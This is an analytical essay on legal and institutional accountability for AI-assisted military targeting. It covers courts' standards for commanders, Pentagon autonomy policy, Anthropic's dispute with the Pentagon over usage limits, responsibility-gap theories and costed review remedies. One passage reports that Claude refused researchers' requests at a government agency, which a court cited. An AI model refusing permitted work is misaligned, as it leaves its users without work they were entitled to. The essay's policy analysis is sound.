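Courts judge such decisions on what the attacker could know at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for laying waste to northern Norway as he retreated. The destruction turned out to be unnecessary, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging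 Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

The standard protects an officer misled by a source they had good reason to trust, but gives less protection to one who never opened the relevant evidence. In the Minab case, a court could more easily fault the reviewers for missing the commercial satellite images than for missing the analyst's notes, which were not in the targeting database.

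The Protocol also requires states to review whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This requirement does not clearly cover targeting software, which is not itself a weapon, though a government could choose to review it as a means of warfare. A review before adoption would also miss later changes, such as lowering the score at which people are put on a target list. Governments are under pressure to review even ordinary weapons faster. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the necessary information.

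### What a commander should have known

Suppose an officer receives a recommendation to bomb a house. The screen shows a name, an address and a score of 87. The officer cannot see the intelligence behind the score and does not know how often such scores are wrong.

The officer is deciding on an attack, so the duty to verify applies to them directly. If they have time to ask for other evidence and don't, they have probably breached that duty. If they ask and nobody can supply any, they cannot tell whether the score is good enough. Under the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the officer should normally refuse.

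Approving the strike anyway would not necessarily be a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who honestly believed the target was a militant would probably lack it. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, so a court following its approach might convict someone who knew the scores were unreliable but approved the strike. An officer who knows nothing about the error rate is harder to convict, which gives armies a perverse incentive to leave officers uninformed.

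Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute applies it to military commanders who knew, or "should have known", that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and who did not take all necessary and reasonable measures. The test in Additional Protocol I is narrower, because it depends on whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that this was happening or about to happen.

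The difference matters when a headquarters does not investigate. A commander who receives no reports of mistaken strikes may have no information in the Protocol's sense, but a court applying the Rome Statute could ask why the commander had not found out. Israeli commanders who saw the result of the reported sample check on Lavender's list would have had information under either test.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software does not count as a subordinate. If the approving officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own order, for example to skip the checks, was criminal. The state can be responsible for an unlawful attack and owe compensation even if no one goes to prison, but that does not identify who should have acted differently.

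### Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

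The directive is meant to reduce the risk of weapons attacking unintended targets. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, including functions that point out or prioritise possible targets for the operator. Software built into a weapon can therefore fall under it, but Maven is a separate system that sends target packages to aircraft and missile crews. A missile that flies to coordinates a person has chosen satisfies the directive, which barely addresses how that person chose them.

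Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for an update. The definitions may soon affect far more money and people. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

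In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appears in a section that promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The clause prevents suppliers from forbidding any use that the law allows. It does not repeal Directive 3000.09, but the directive is only a policy, so a supplier that relies on it has no lasting guarantee.

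An older set of principles, the six tenets for responsible military AI in a 2021 memo, has even less force. The tenets include oversight and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the officials' answers show that a memo does little to guarantee that projects follow its tenets.

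Congress could write firmer limits into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

### Anthropic's two red lines

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

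In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On its face, the ban on autonomous warfare would not have stopped an officer from using Claude to rank targets for human approval, so most decision support would have been unaffected even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions.

Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The democratic argument for his position is strong. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict the armed forces, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. The Pentagon also worried about its operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told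 him the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

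His two limits need different defences. One can be defended on the grounds that a manufacturer who tests a product knows things about its failures that a buyer may not. The limit on surveillance depends more on a view of citizens' rights, which is normally a matter for legislators. A company may still refuse to sell a service for a use it considers wrong, as Google did when it left Project Maven. Such a refusal threatens national defence only if the government cannot buy the service elsewhere. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI in its classified systems.

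Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. When the company refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and, on 3 March, formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

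| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the risk involve hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's influence over the model | It cannot access or alter a deployed model | It trains the model and could in theory supply updates |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | No violation |
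| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's reasons thin and inconsistent. The Pentagon based its entire rationale on a four-page memo that called Anthropic hostile, yet two days after the date on the memo, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its public criticism.

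Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. The court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' requests at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. But according to the California court, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to its tools' use in the operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

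The two laws differ, so one designation can be lawful and the other unlawful. The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile because it concerns the same conduct.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon has good reason to distrust a supplier because its model is unpredictable, officers also have reason to be careful with recommendations from any similar model, including Claude's replacements.

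On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former security officials supported the request, arguing that companies will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep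 Anthropic's products out of its systems.

### Gaps, crumple zones and advance orders

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but nobody can fully predict what a machine that learns will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that it could be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for a machine's choice, and pointless to blame the machine.

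The best argument for holding someone responsible for what an unpredictable machine does is that somebody chose to use it. A person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they did not predict which child it would bite. The argument is even stronger for decision-support systems, because a person also approves each strike. But it is weaker when knowledge is scattered, so that the analyst knows the building has changed, the engineer knows what the software checks, and the officer who approves the strike knows neither.

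The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator had little control but takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Her description also fits the officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003. An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer, although others had designed the system and trained the crews.

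Often, however, nobody takes the blame. No one was disciplined for the Tornado shootdown, and the Pentagon has not said who approved the strike on the school in Minab. Armies have reason to protect their operators, because a trial would reveal what the operators' superiors had told them to do. Elish's idea also does not settle how much blame an operator deserves, and some are careless.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposes a way for commanders to remain responsible when events move too fast for them to follow. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she borrows from medicine, where patients write advance directives stating which treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. A commander would likewise deliberate before an operation and record what an autonomous system may do, under which conditions and within what limits. Unlike meaningful human control, this approach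 has commanders make the main decision before the operation, when they still have time to think.

The medical comparison is also the weakest part of the proposal. A patient accepts risks to their own body, but a commander would accept them on behalf of civilians who have no say. Conditions can also change after the commander signs. The Israeli army's reported limits on civilian deaths were advance orders of this kind, and they let officers approve strikes without weighing the particular case. An advance order might work better if it expired after a day or when many people fled into the area.

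### A hearing, UN talks and nuclear pledges

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions decision-support systems and raises the question of whether existing law is enough. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university; none came from the Pentagon or Palantir.

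Most international talks have focused on autonomous weapons. The main forum is a group of experts in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one government can block a text. Broader efforts on military AI include a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, a "blueprint for action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a UN General Assembly resolution from December 2024. None of the three is legally binding.

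Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to handle decision-support systems: add them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no special approach. The existing talks already cover human control, but adding these systems would give states that cannot agree on weapons more to disagree about. In a separate process, states could examine how officers come to rely on advice, but it would need new money and political support. Blanchard and Bruun do not choose between the options, but they recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed.

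Pledges on nuclear weapons are clearer. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy had gone further and promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. Under the narrower pledge, software could assemble the warning of an attack and rank the responses, as long as a president gave the order. Like the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, the president might have very little time and no independent way to check the warning. Neither pledge provides for inspections, and a later government can abandon either.

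### What five remedies would cost

Armies can improve their checks without waiting for a treaty. The workloads in this table are invented, but they give an idea of the scale for a headquarters with a list of 1,000 fixed targets.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Assumed work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Officers approve at a glance | Two reviewers, 10 minutes each per target | 333 |
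| Logged reasons | Nobody can explain the decision later | 3 minutes per target | 50 |
| Independent challenge | Reviewers rely on each other | 30 minutes each for 200 targets | 100 |
| Data-age warnings | Old entries look current | 15 minutes each for 400 flagged targets | 100 |
| Audit | Nobody has measured the error rate | One hour each for 150 targets | 150 |

The first four remedies come before the strike and take 583 hours of work, or about two and a half days for 20 people working 12-hour shifts. That delay is serious when an army wants to surprise its enemy, but small when the targets are buildings that have been on a list for years. Mobile launchers would need an exemption, and commanders would be tempted to call too many targets urgent.

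A minimum review time would do the most to prevent the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described, but the rule would also need to state what the officer must look at. An officer can wait out the required time without reading anything, and spending ten minutes on a file that contains only a score is not much better than spending 20 seconds.

A logged reason should include the evidence the officer relied on and the date of the newest image they opened. Staff in a hurry will paste in standard phrases, so someone has to read a sample of the entries. The Pentagon already requires its software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon's counter-drone policy requires officials to document their reasons if they deny a request to use a counter-drone system.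 If targeting rules required reasons only when an officer refused a strike, approving it would become the easier choice.

Independent challenge means that someone outside the targeting team uses different sources to try to show that a target is wrong, and can stop the strike until they get an answer. It is the best remedy for circular validation, as in Belgrade and Minab. It needs skilled people whom commanders may prefer to use elsewhere, and it will annoy planners. The challengers should pick some of their 200 cases at random. If they examined only targets that the database showed near schools or hospitals, they could miss a school that the database listed as a naval building.

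Data-age warnings are easy to program because the software only has to compare dates. Getting new images and answering the warnings take more work, and staff who see hundreds of warnings a day may start to dismiss them. The warnings also catch only errors caused by outdated data. If Lavender wrongly flagged a man because of a phone call he had made that morning, no warning would appear, because the data would be recent.

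Audits can show commanders how often the process fails, although they come too late for anyone a mistaken strike has killed. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong target (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). To recognise the mistake, the auditors would need evidence from outside the original file and access to secret intelligence. An audit would also make it harder for a commander to claim later that they could not have known.

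The defence secretary could order all five measures for Maven without a new law. He or a successor could also withdraw them unless Congress made them compulsory and paid for the staff. The Pentagon similarly let its civilian harm programme shrink before the war with Iran.
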